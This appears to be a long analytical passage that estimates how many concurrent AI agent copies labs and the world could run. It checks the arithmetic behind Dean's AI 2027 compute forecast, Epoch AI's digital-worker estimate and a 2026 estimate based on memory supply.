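Speed is greatest when each replica runs on ten chips and serves only ten copies. The chips then read 5.3 TB per step with a combined bandwidth of 7,200 TB per second.

| 1,000 chips | Most copies | Fastest copies |
|---|---|---|
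| Weight replicas | 1,000 | 100 |
| Copies per replica | 440 | 10 |
| Concurrent copies | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second, each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens per second, total | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

The fast copies run 30 times as fast, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so total output falls by 93%. Dean's figure of 1,350 also assumes that communication between the ten chips never slows them down. The figure is better treated as an upper limit on speed than as a setting a lab would use.

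### The figures for 2027

A fleet can run anywhere between these extremes. Dean assumed that the lab would care about equally for speed and for number, and read off an average for each quarter:

| | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference chips | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Parameters, dense-equivalent | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 5 trillion | 2 trillion |
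| Concurrent copies | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second, each copy | 230 | 290 | 360 | 430 |
| Tokens per second, total | 69 million | 116 million | 180 million | 258 million |

At $600,000 each, the chips would cost $2.4 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the last. In the scenario, the model shrinks during the year because the copies find ways to fit the same abilities into fewer parameters. The last column comes from the scenario's "race" ending, in which OpenBrain continues development at full speed.

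Dean doesn't say how many replicas the lab would load, but the number can be estimated from the memory formula. If each replica in the first quarter covers four chips and serves 300 copies, it reads 12.5 TB per step at 2,880 TB per second. That gives 230 tokens per second, which matches the table. On these assumptions, 300,000 copies would need 1,000 weight replicas. If each copy still needs 25 GB in the later quarters, the figures for those quarters fit about six chips per replica, so the lab would have 1,000 replicas in the second quarter and nearly 1,700 in the fourth.

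These copies are much faster than the ones in earlier estimates. Each of Davidson's 300,000 copies of GPT-4 wrote ten tokens per second, while each of Dean's 300,000 writes 230. Dean equates 500 words per second with 50 times human thinking speed, which makes human speed 10 words, or about 13 tokens, per second. (The LessWrong page *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* includes the same reading of Dean's chart.) By that measure, a copy runs at about 17 times human speed in the first quarter and 32 times in the last.

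The scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues uses fewer, faster copies than Dean's table. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at 30 times human speed, and in September it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times. If human speed is 13 tokens per second, these copies produce roughly 80 million and 200 million tokens per second in total. Dean's averages for the same quarters are close, at 69 million and 180 million, so the scenario and the table imply similar hardware.

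*AI 2027* also converts copies into workers. The 200,000 copies of Agent-3 match 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. The conversion uses four copies per coder because, according to AI Futures Project's *Footnotes*, each automated coder delegates parts of its work to other copies. (A footnote in the scenario's PDF gives eight copies per coder, but 200,000 divided by 50,000 is four.) The copies therefore do the work of 1.5 million top coders at any moment, or of 6.3 million working 40-hour weeks, since the copies never stop. *AI 2027* nevertheless forecasts that this workforce would make algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because research requires more than coding.

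### Does the arithmetic hold up?

The 25 GB of cached state per copy needs a closer look. In the main text, Dean gives the model 250 layers and a hidden dimension of 50,000, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. Storing full keys and values for 20,000 tokens would take:

20,000 tokens × 50,000 numbers × 250 layers × 2 (key and value) × 0.5 bytes = 250 GB

At that size, the 11 TB on each chip would hold only 44 copies. Dean gets 440 by multiplying the cached state by 0.1, in an endnote, to account for grouped-query attention, a design in which several parts of the attention step share the same keys and values. The main text omits this factor, so a reader who repeats the calculation from the stated dimensions gets an answer ten times smaller.

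The factor is reasonable and probably cautious. Even after the reduction, Dean's model stores 1.25 MB per token of context, 38 times as much as the roughly 33 KB stored by Kimi K2.6, the open model in Epoch AI's worked example. But Dean's context of 20,000 tokens looks short compared with the median of 142,000 in the coding sessions described earlier. A 142,000-token context would take 178 GB at Dean's rate and 4.6 GB at Kimi's. A much larger model than Kimi would need more than 4.6 GB, so 25 GB per copy is plausible even though the assumptions behind it are outdated.

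The dense-equivalent unit also understates how much memory a model needs. Dean's example of a 10-trillion dense-equivalent model is a mixture of experts with 2.5 trillion active parameters and 20 trillion in total. All 20 trillion must be in memory, and at 4 bits each they take up 10 TB, twice what 10 trillion would need. That would leave about 6 TB for cached state and reduce the maximum from 440 copies per chip to 240. The average number of copies per chip in each quarter is far lower, so the copies would still fit, but each step would take longer.

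(An endnote also describes the chip's memory as 360 stacks of 24 GB, which would make 8.6 TB and not 17.8 TB. The 24 is probably a slip, because Dean's figures for a planned Nvidia chip imply about 48 GB for a stack of that height, and 360 of those would hold 17.3 TB.)

Dean's calculation accounts only for memory, but arithmetic also limits how many copies a chip can run. A chip running 440 copies at 45 tokens per second each generates about 20,000 tokens per second. If the model used 10 trillion parameters for every token, this would take 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A chip equal to 100 H100s can do about that much at 4-bit precision, but only if it never idles, and it would have no capacity left for reading input. The mixture-of-experts model in Dean's example needs a quarter as much arithmetic, which leaves some spare capacity.

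Research agents would probably need more capacity than that. If they read as much as the coding sessions did, with 16 new input tokens for each output token, one chip could generate only about 4,700 tokens per second, even with the mixture of experts and perfect use of its arithmetic units. The 4,000 chips of early 2027 could then run about 80,000 copies at 230 tokens per second instead of 300,000, which is probably the most important correction here. The loss would be smaller for sessions that read less. A lab could also avoid some of it by processing input on chips with more arithmetic capacity relative to their memory, such as ordinary Nvidia chips, but then the research copies would use more than 6% of its compute.

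The 6% also depends on the lab having enough of the special chips. To match the bandwidth of 4,000 2027-ICs, a lab would need 5,000 racks of GB300s. Those racks have the arithmetic speed of about 900,000 H100s, compared with 400,000 for the special chips, so the same copies would take about 13% of the lab's 7 million H100-equivalents. Dean rightly expected labs to build their own inference chips. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* introduced one in August 2026, which OpenAI used AI to design. But the share of compute would still roughly double if a lab had to use GB300s because it didn't have enough of its own chips by early 2027.

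Dean also assumes the full advertised bandwidth. Real systems achieve less, but speculative decoding can make up most of the shortfall, so this simplification may introduce little error.

The forecast's summary gives a higher total output than its table. In the summary, Dean expects about a million copies by the end of 2027, each running at 500 words per second, on the same 6% of compute. That is about 667 million tokens per second, 2.6 times the table's average of 258 million for the last quarter. Different dates could explain some of the gap, since the summary's figure is for the end of December and the table's is an average from October onwards, when the fleet is smaller. But total output in the table grows by only 43% between the third quarter and the fourth, so a few weeks of extra growth would not close the gap.

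The headline figure is physically possible. A million copies on 10,000 chips is 100 per chip, and with 25 GB of cached state each, the memory limit would cap each copy at 288 tokens per second. If each copy needed less than about 10 GB, it could reach 667 tokens per second. Cached state might well shrink that much in a model with a fifth as many parameters, but Dean doesn't show this calculation. The figure of 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second is better supported, and is probably the best single number to take from the forecast for late 2027.

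### How the assumptions compare with 2025 and 2026

The informed part of the forecast, about the world's total compute, has held up well. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, and that perhaps 16 million of those were running.

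Dean assumed that the leading lab would average 4 million in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at 1.74 million at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's earlier article suggested growth of about four times during 2026. Steady growth at that rate would mean an average of about 3.8 million over the year and about 7 million at its end, which is also Dean's figure for the first quarter of 2027. Epoch AI converts chips by their peak 8-bit speed and Dean by a similar measure of processing performance, so their figures are roughly comparable. The 7 million depends on a growth forecast from May 2026 and is less certain than the 2025 figure.

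The guess that 4% of the lab's compute would run research copies in 2026 is harder to test. Epoch AI found that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development and serving users in 2025, after research and development had the larger share in 2024. Dean had expected the share for customers to fall slightly in 2025, to 30%. OpenAI therefore had a smaller share left for everything else than Dean expected, but this doesn't contradict the 4%, because Epoch AI's research category combines research copies with training and experiments.

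Dean gives no number of copies for 2026, but the method can be used to estimate one. Four percent of 4 million H100-equivalents is 160,000, or about 890 racks of GB300s. At 120 copies of Dean's 10-trillion-parameter model per rack, they could run about 107,000 copies at 72 tokens per second. A smaller model would allow more copies or faster ones, and fewer copies could run if they had to read a lot.

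*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace overall, with compute growth mostly on schedule. A simple average over all 15 quantitative predictions gave 75%, but seven of them concerned compute, so AI Futures Project preferred to average by category. The speedup that AI brought to research was behind schedule, mainly because the forecast had overestimated it at the start.

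They made one exception for compute. Their best guess was that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger training run than OpenAI's run for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though they were very unsure. This probably explains why others have judged the compute predictions more harshly, since a lab can have as many chips as Dean predicted without using them for one very large training run. *AI 2027 Tracker*, a LessWrong post that follows 53 predictions from the scenario, finds that the increases in compute are mostly behind schedule.

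If training runs are smaller than Dean expected, the lab could run more copies. Under Dean's scaling rule, a model trained on a quarter of the compute has half the parameters, so each replica needs less memory and less arithmetic per token. However, each copy would be less capable and might not be good enough to do the research.

In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to AI 2027 explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were later. In the 2026 grading, they calculated that progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would put the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers, the period moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. These dates are based only on evidence from 2025.

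If automation arrives later but chip deliveries stay on schedule, the lab will have more hardware when it first has a use for that many research copies. Dean's lab has 7 million H100-equivalents in early 2027 and 15 million by the end of the year. A lab that first automated its coding in mid-2028 would have at least 15 million, and 6% of them would run more than twice as many copies of the same model, at the same speed, as 6% of the early-2027 fleet.

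## Epoch's 2025 estimate for OpenAI: 7 million human-equivalent workers

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, Epoch AI, October 2025) started from hardware that OpenAI already had, whereas Dean had to imagine both the chips and the model. It estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The article was a first step towards asking how close AI was to causing explosive economic growth. A lab can double its number of chips in a year, much faster than the human workforce can double.

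A digital worker in their sense is a human-equivalent worker, and the calculation is a single division:

workers = tokens the lab generates per day / tokens that equal one person's working day

Both numbers are hard to pin down, the second much more so.

### Nineteen trillion tokens a day

Denain and colleagues estimated OpenAI's output from its chips and also from its message counts.

Epoch used press reports to estimate that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with 44% of them, or about 480,000, running models. It assumed that these chips reached 5–30% of their advertised arithmetic speed, which gave about 10²⁵ FLOP per day. (At full speed, 480,000 H100s could do about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP per day at 8-bit precision, so Epoch's figure of 10²⁵ implies a utilization of around 12%.) Epoch guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had 50 to 300 billion active parameters and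 so needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Dividing 10²⁵ by those figures gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens per day, which Epoch states as roughly 10 to 100 trillion.

The estimate accounts for the memory limit by assuming low utilization. Denain and colleagues note that a more sophisticated method would model the lab's total memory bandwidth directly, as the AI 2027 forecast tried to do.

Epoch started from ChatGPT's 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.627 billion a day in June 2025. Three more months of growth at that rate would bring the total to about 4 billion a day by September. At an average of 4,000 tokens per message, ChatGPT would generate 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch added a quarter of that for the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, and reached 20 trillion.

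The weakest input is the 4,000 tokens per message, for which Denain and colleagues give no source. That is about 3,000 words, far longer than an ordinary chat answer, so it presumably includes reasoning that users don't see. With 1,000 tokens per message, the same calculation would give only 5 trillion tokens.

Epoch's figure for the API looks too low. Three days after Epoch's article came out, OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion tokens per minute on the API at its DevDay conference (Willison 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). That is 8.6 trillion per day, more than twice the 4 trillion Epoch had allowed for. But OpenAI's figure may include input tokens, which outnumber output tokens by hundreds to one in coding sessions.

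Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens per day. One estimate uses OpenAI's chips to work out how much it could produce, and the other uses messages to work out how much its customers used. Their overlap is somewhat reassuring, but a range of 10 to 100 trillion is so wide that the overlap is weak evidence. Denain and colleagues also compare their result with Google's 980 trillion tokens for July 2025, or about 32 trillion per day (they give 35). Google's figure is for tokens processed, so it probably includes input as well as output.

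Nineteen trillion tokens per day is about 220 million per second. Dean expected the research copies alone to produce slightly more, 258 million per second, at the end of 2027.

### How many tokens make a working day

Denain and colleagues first assumed that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. They assumed that people think at 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. The assumed thinking speed is about 8.4 tokens per second, close to Davidson's ten and about five times Aschenbrenner's 1.7.

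The other conversion is based on how many tokens a model uses to complete a task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, gives models software tasks and records how long people take to do the same ones. According to Denain and colleagues, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, such as debugging a program. At eight such tasks a day, one person's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens are enough for a day's work by 2.4 to 24 million people.

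This conversion is better for research because it measures how many tokens the model uses to finish a job, including tokens a person would not have needed, such as those used to reread its own code or try wrong fixes. But both numbers in the division must count the same kind of token. Denain and colleagues price all of METR's tokens at GPT-5's output rate, so they seem to treat them all as output tokens. If some were input tokens, the true number of workers would be higher.

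A rougher conversion gives a similar answer. In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed estimated from API prices and chip rental costs that half an hour on an H100 equals an hour of expert labor on tasks that models can already do. OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents supply 11.5 million chip-hours per day. At that rate, they would do 23 million hours of labor per day, the work of 2.9 million people on eight-hour days.

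The number of human-equivalent workers could be much smaller on harder tasks. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Toby Ord used a METR chart to estimate that GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work replaced on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and $120 per hour on tasks that take two hours. *GPT-5 Medium (August 2025)*, a benchmark page from Princeton, lists the model's price as $10 per million output tokens. If all the money went on output, the model would use 1.3 million tokens per hour of human work on the shorter tasks and 12 million on the longer ones.

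| Basis for the conversion | Tokens per working day | Workers from 19 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens per minute | 48,000 | 400 million |
| Thinking at 380 words per minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
| METR's tasks, low end | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR's tasks, high end | 8 million | 2.4 million |
| Ord's cost for 45-minute tasks | 10.4 million | 1.8 million |
| Ord's cost for two-hour tasks | 96 million | 200,000 |

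The last two rows are probably too pessimistic. Ord warns that METR seems to have estimated GPT-5's costs from the prices of an older model, o1, and that the true costs could be several times lower. His method also uses the budget a model needs to reach a given task length, which is more than it spends on a typical success. If the estimated costs were four times too high, the 45-minute figure would fall inside the range Denain and colleagues used, but the two-hour figure would still be three times above the top of it. So tokens per hour of work probably do rise as tasks approach the limit of what a model can do, and a worker count based on easy tasks would be too high for difficult ones.

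### From two conversions to one median

Denain and colleagues combined the conversions because they did not know how many human tokens equal one GPT-5 token, and thought the answer varied by task. In translation, for example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. They therefore did not want to rely entirely on the assumption that human and GPT-5 tokens are worth the same, or on the conversion based on METR's software tasks.

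Epoch gives the weighting of the two conversions only in its published code, but the result suggests that METR's tasks had more influence. The midpoint of 2.4 million and 24 million on a logarithmic scale is 7.6 million, close to the final median of 7 million. Giving that midpoint and 80 million equal weight, again on a logarithmic scale, would have produced about 25 million.

The 90% interval is wide because both inputs are uncertain. An output of 100 trillion tokens per day at 240,000 per worker gives about 420 million workers, while 10 trillion at 8 million per worker gives 1.25 million. The interval's upper end is lower than 420 million, at around 300 million, because reaching that extreme requires both inputs to be at the ends of their ranges at once. Its lower end, 400,000, is below 1.25 million, so the code must allow for less favorable inputs than the ranges in the article. Even if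 the whole calculation is sound, the true number is probably several times higher or lower than 7 million, and a tenfold difference would not be surprising.

### The brain-based alternative

The older method assigns each worker the compute of a human brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, instead of counting tokens. That is 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per day, so OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP per day would be enough for about 116,000 workers, which Denain and colleagues round to 100,000.

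Epoch's article describes the 100,000 figure as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only 70 times 100,000. A factor of 500 would fit a median of about 50 million, which would also match the phrase "tens of millions of digital workers" in the article's tagline. The factor and the tagline may both be left over from an earlier version of the calculation, but this is a guess.

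Even a factor of 70 overstates the disagreement, because the brain method counts brains that work around the clock and the token method counts people who work eight hours a day. A brain does 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in eight hours, so the same fleet would match the daily work of nearly 350,000 people, about a twentieth of 7 million. With Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the brain, the fleet would match 3.5 million people, well inside the interval.

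The remaining difference comes from how much computation each method allows for a day's work. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, the METR conversion allows 8 × 10¹⁶ to 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is 6 to 360 times less than the brain method. For tasks GPT-5 can do, METR's evidence is more relevant, since the model did the tasks with that much computation and nobody has measured how many FLOP a brain needs. The brain figure might be a better guide to a future system that can do everything a person can, if it needs far more computation per hour of work. Denain and colleagues regard both methods as highly uncertain.

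### What a research share would amount to

The 7 million covers all the hardware that OpenAI used to run models, most of which served customers. If OpenAI had assigned 5% of that hardware to research (an illustrative share, not one from the article), that would be 24,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2% of the company's total. This is close to the 30,000 that Dean's percentages imply for the leading lab's research copies in 2025. It would supply 350,000 human-equivalent workers, with an interval from 20,000 to 15 million.

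Denain and colleagues estimate that the frontier AI labs have around 10,000 staff in total, not all of them researchers. So 5% of one lab's inference hardware would supply 35 times as many workers as all those labs employed, and at least twice as many at the low end of the interval. They mention that a lab could concentrate its digital workers on AI research and so get more of them sooner.

However, these workers could only do tasks that 2025 AI could do. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released soon after the article, had a 50% time horizon of 162 minutes (range 75 to 350), meaning it succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person that long. A human-equivalent worker in this estimate can therefore complete eight separate one-hour tasks, but it can't take over a research project for a day. Someone still has to divide the project into one-hour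 tasks and find which results are wrong.

The number of workers also falls if the work is near the limit of the model's ability, as much research would be. At Ord's cost for two-hour tasks, 5% of the fleet would supply about 10,000 workers, the same as the labs' human staff. That cost is probably too high, but the result shows how much the 35-to-1 ratio depends on choosing tasks that GPT-5 can do fairly easily.

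The number of concurrent copies could also differ from 7 million, because it depends on how fast each copy runs, which Denain and colleagues say they gloss over. OpenAI's 220 million tokens per second would come from 6.7 million copies if each wrote 33 tokens per second, but from fewer than a million if each wrote 230, the speed of Dean's early-2027 copies.

### Inputs that are now out of date

OpenAI has far more hardware than it did in October 2025. If it grows as forecast from Epoch AI's later estimate, it will reach about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, more than six times the 1.1 million in the article. Denain and colleagues noted that OpenAI's spending on compute had roughly doubled in a year, from $6 billion to $13 billion, and cautioned that growth might slow. But Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the spending was tripling each year. If the share of chips running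 models and the tokens from each H100-equivalent stayed the same, 7 million H100-equivalents would raise the estimate from 7 million workers to about 45 million. Newer chips can do more agent work per H100-equivalent, which would raise the estimate further, while a larger model would lower it.

The usage figures are just as old. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that its APIs alone were processing more than 15 billion tokens per minute, or about 21.6 trillion per day. That exceeds the 19 trillion that Denain and colleagues estimated for all of OpenAI's products, although here too the total may include input. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), the Japanese edition of its conference recap, gives a total of 1.2 billion users, compared with more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users a year earlier. API traffic has grown much faster than the number of users, so multiplying ChatGPT messages by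 an average length would now miss a larger share of the chips' workload.

The conversion to workers is probably the most outdated part of the estimate, and it is unclear whether it now gives too many workers or too few. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with models that can do much longer tasks. These models may need fewer tokens for a one-hour task, but a lab would also give them work that GPT-5 could not do, and METR's 2025 results cannot show how many tokens that work would take. Epoch AI's 2026 count avoids this conversion by counting running sessions instead of workers.

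## Epoch's 2026 estimate from memory supply: 33 to 171 million agents worldwide

Counting running sessions avoids the conversion to workers, but it still requires estimating how many chips there will be and how many sessions each can run. Jason Li estimated both for the whole world in *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* (October 2026). Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page reports the result as 33 to 171 million concurrent agents running frontier models, and lists the supply of high-bandwidth memory, serving benchmarks and agent-hour costs as inputs. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

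These totals cover all the world's AI chips made with that memory and assume every chip runs agents. Each lab will own only a fraction of the chips, and many will be used for training, experiments and chat.

### Why start from memory

Li and Bye start from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the weights and cached state, because its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can produce. They can therefore use a forecast of memory shipments to estimate the maximum number of chips without predicting each company's orders.

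To look for bottlenecks, Epoch AI estimated supply and demand separately for three components of AI chips. For advanced silicon wafers, it scaled up from the revenue of TSMC, which makes about 90% of the world's output. For HBM, it measured supply in dollars, starting from public statements by the memory maker Micron about the size of the market. Spending on components also suggests that memory is scarce. Epoch AI found that memory's share rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while the share for processor dies stayed at 13–14%. (Newer chips also carry more memory, so scarcity may explain only part of the rise.)

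Agents add to the memory shortage. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, links their constant rereading of cached text to rising demand for memory. Memory thus limits both how many chips manufacturers can build and how many agents fit on each chip, so a count of agents that starts from memory should be more reliable than one that starts from FLOP.

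### From memory to chips

Li and Bye convert projected HBM shipments for 2025 through 2027 into GB300-equivalents, the number of Nvidia GB300 chips that the memory could supply. The simplest version of this conversion divides the total memory by the 288 GB in each GB300.

According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, one GB300 sustained 57.5 concurrent agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro in the AA-AgentPerf benchmark. If Li used that result, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300-equivalents, which would have 9.5 billion GB of memory in total. That is about ten times the number of GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025.

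The inferred 33 million GB300s agree fairly well with Dean's forecast for AI 2027. At 2.5 H100s per GB300, they equal about 83 million H100s. Dean expected a world total of 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, including chips from before 2025.

Memory bandwidth matches the estimate less closely. At 8 TB per second each, 33 million GB300s would have a combined bandwidth of 264 million TB per second. Epoch AI put the total bandwidth shipped, probably up to about the end of 2025, at 68 to 75 million TB per second, growing by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year. At that pace, the total would pass 264 million in about a year, long before the end of 2027. The memory shortage may slow that growth. Alternatively, the chips of 2026 and 2027 may read each gigabyte faster than a GB300 does, in which case dividing by gigabytes gives too few agents.

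### Agents per chip and the cost of an agent-hour

AA-AgentPerf comes close to measuring the number Li needed because, according to Nvidia, its recorded coding sessions alternate between reasoning and tool use. Callahan points out in *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark* that Nvidia helped develop the benchmark. The 57.5 is also Nvidia's own result, so an ordinary operator might get fewer.

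Outsiders can't run such a benchmark on closed models like those of Anthropic and OpenAI, because they don't have the weights. They can instead estimate how many agents a chip can run from the cost of an agent-hour, which is one agent running for one hour. In an invented example, a chip that costs $6 an hour can run two agents that each use $3 of computation an hour.

Some of the published results suggest that an agent-hour would sell for about $50. The October 8, 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, by Elliot Stewart, includes a chart of five models. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, has the lowest count, at 30 to 60 million agents. Li and Bye estimate that annual revenue would be $2.6 to $5.3 trillion if 20% of the compute served paying customers at current API prices. A fifth of 30 million agents running all year would supply 53 billion agent-hours, so $2.6 trillion works out to about $50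 per agent-hour. The upper ends, 60 million agents and $5.3 trillion, also give about $50. This match suggests, but doesn't prove, that both ranges come from the same calculation. If the $5.3 trillion instead applied to the maximum of 171 million agents, each agent-hour would sell for about $18.

Token prices imply a cost lower than $50 an hour. In its analysis of a possible compute crunch, Epoch AI calculated that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier Anthropic model, along with 25 input tokens for each output token. At that price, an agent writing 35 tokens per second without a break would produce 3 million a day and cost about $7.60 an hour. The coding sessions described earlier had about 320 input tokens, mostly cached, for each output token. Longer contexts could therefore explain much of the gap between $7.60 and $50, and a higher price for Fable 5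 could explain some of it.

With 33 million chips, the results look like this:

| Model | Concurrent agents | Agents per GB300-equivalent | Full-time workers, by hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30–60 million | 0.9–1.8 | 130–250 million |
| Frontier models, full range | 33–171 million | 1–5 | 140–720 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 57.5 | 8 billion |

The 30 million for Fable 5 is slightly below the full range because it is rounded. One to five agents per chip is 72 to about 370 agents per 72-chip rack. That range includes the 120 copies per rack assumed earlier for Dean's 10-trillion-parameter model.

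A lab could probably run more copies of its own model than these figures imply. API prices include profit, and an estimate that starts from prices has to guess how much. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI earns a gross margin of about 50% on its GPT models, so half the price would pay for something other than serving the model. If an estimator treated the whole price as a cost, the number of agents would come out at half its true value. (An uncertain margin might also be why the range for Fable 5 spans a factor of two.)

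The last column multiplies the number of agents by 4.2, because an agent can run 168 hours a week and a person works about 40. Even 33 million agents would run for more hours than the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States work. The factor of 4.2 assumes that an agent gets as much done in an hour as a person. At 35 tokens per second, an agent running continuously writes 21 million tokens a week. In the METR results that Denain and colleagues used, GPT-5 needed 4 to 40 million tokens to do software tasks that would take a person a five-day week. An agent with GPT-5's efficiency would therefore replace between half a worker and five workers, and 4.2 is near the top of that range.

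### What moves the result

Context length has a very large effect. Epoch AI's estimates of what the GB200s and GB300s of late 2025 could produce with Kimi K2.6 can be turned into agents by dividing by 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI took as the slowest speed users would accept:

| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Agents | Agents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 168 |
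| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 4 |

The last row is too pessimistic for most agents, because Epoch AI assumed that every request was new and the model had to process all 128,000 tokens. If a server already has 95% of the text cached, the model only has to process the other 6,400 tokens. Caching is probably why each chip could serve 57.5 agents in AA-AgentPerf, even though coding sessions have long contexts.

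Reusing an agent's cached context saves arithmetic but takes up memory. Each GB300 in a rack of 72 can hold about 60 of Kimi K2.6's 4.6 GB contexts in addition to its share of the model's weights. Quilici and colleagues built their benchmark for contexts of up to a million tokens. At that length, each agent would need 33 GB, and only eight would fit on each GB300 unless the server moved the cached state of waiting agents to cheaper storage.

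Idle time raises the number of agents that chips can support, because an agent uses less compute while it waits. AA-AgentPerf includes tool use, so some of its 57.5 agents are presumably waiting at any moment. A lab whose agents launched trial training runs and waited hours for the results could keep far more sessions open than one whose agents wrote code all day, but it would not get more work out of the chips.

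The choice of model matters more than these other factors. DeepSeek V4 Pro allows between 32 and 63 times as many agents as Claude Fable 5. The gap probably reflects differences in active parameters, cached state per token and the profit in API prices, but the public figures don't separate their effects. Li assumed 2026 models throughout. Stewart also describes work by David Roodman and Luke Emberson, who found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling by about 47% per quarter, a 13-fold drop each year. By the end of 2027, agents as capable as today's frontier models might therefore need far less hardware each. Labs doing research would probably use much of that saving to run more capable models, which would limit the number of copies.

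Finally, memory shipped in 2027 may not be in use until 2028, because it first has to be built into chips and servers, which then need data centers with enough power. Running 1.9 billion agents would take about 31 gigawatts at the 61,400 agents per megawatt that Wccftech reports for the GB300. If only 80% of the chips sold were running at the end of 2027, as Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025, the range for frontier models would fall to between 26 and 137 million.

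### A total for every user and every use

Even that lower range assumes that the chips only run agents. If 20% of the compute ran them, the share that Li and Bye assume serves paying customers, there would be 7 to 34 million frontier agents in the world. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, though the share used by OpenAI and Anthropic was growing. One lab could therefore assign only a small part of Li's 33 to 171 million agents to research, and most of those agents would be working for other people.

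### Capacity, demand and the price of a research copy

The amount of hardware a lab can spare for research depends partly on customer demand. In May 2026, Epoch AI concluded that demand for tokens was probably growing much faster than supply. It estimated that the computing speed of the world's chips was growing 3.4 times a year and their memory bandwidth 4.1 times. The slower of the two limits growth in serving capacity in the long run, so Epoch put that growth at 3.4 times a year for a fixed model and context length.

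Demand was harder to measure. Google reported serving 1.2 billion tokens per second, probably including input tokens. Epoch AI converted this to about 130 million output tokens per second. Google's traffic and a separate estimate for all providers had both grown about tenfold in a year. Epoch AI also estimated demand if every programmer who used AI daily used as many tokens as employees of Meta or Apple. Meta's 85,000 employees had used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which works out to roughly a million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. With 30 million programmers worldwide, 47% of them daily users, demand would be 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second.

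With requests of 25,000 tokens, supply was 6 billion. If demand started at 4 billion, and supply and demand kept growing at the estimated rates, demand would overtake supply within five months. If demand started at 200 million, it would take a little over three years. So the size of the gap was very uncertain, although Anthropic had already cut usage quotas at peak hours.

Li has since found that capacity for agents grew 4.6 times in a year, faster than the earlier figure of 3.4 times. 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times, so each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as the year before. If capacity kept growing 4.6 times a year, demand starting at 200 million tokens per second would take more than four years to catch up. Even so, demand for the chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, updated in November 2026.

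Usage has also grown quickly. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that weekly token usage on its marketplace, which routes requests to many models, grew 46-fold, from 5.4 trillion in the first week of December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. The share from agents rose from 19% to 79%. This is weak evidence about the whole market, because OpenRouter may have gained customers from other services and agents reread the same text dozens or hundreds of times. A cached token takes much less computation than a new one, so the load on the chips probably grew by less than the token count.

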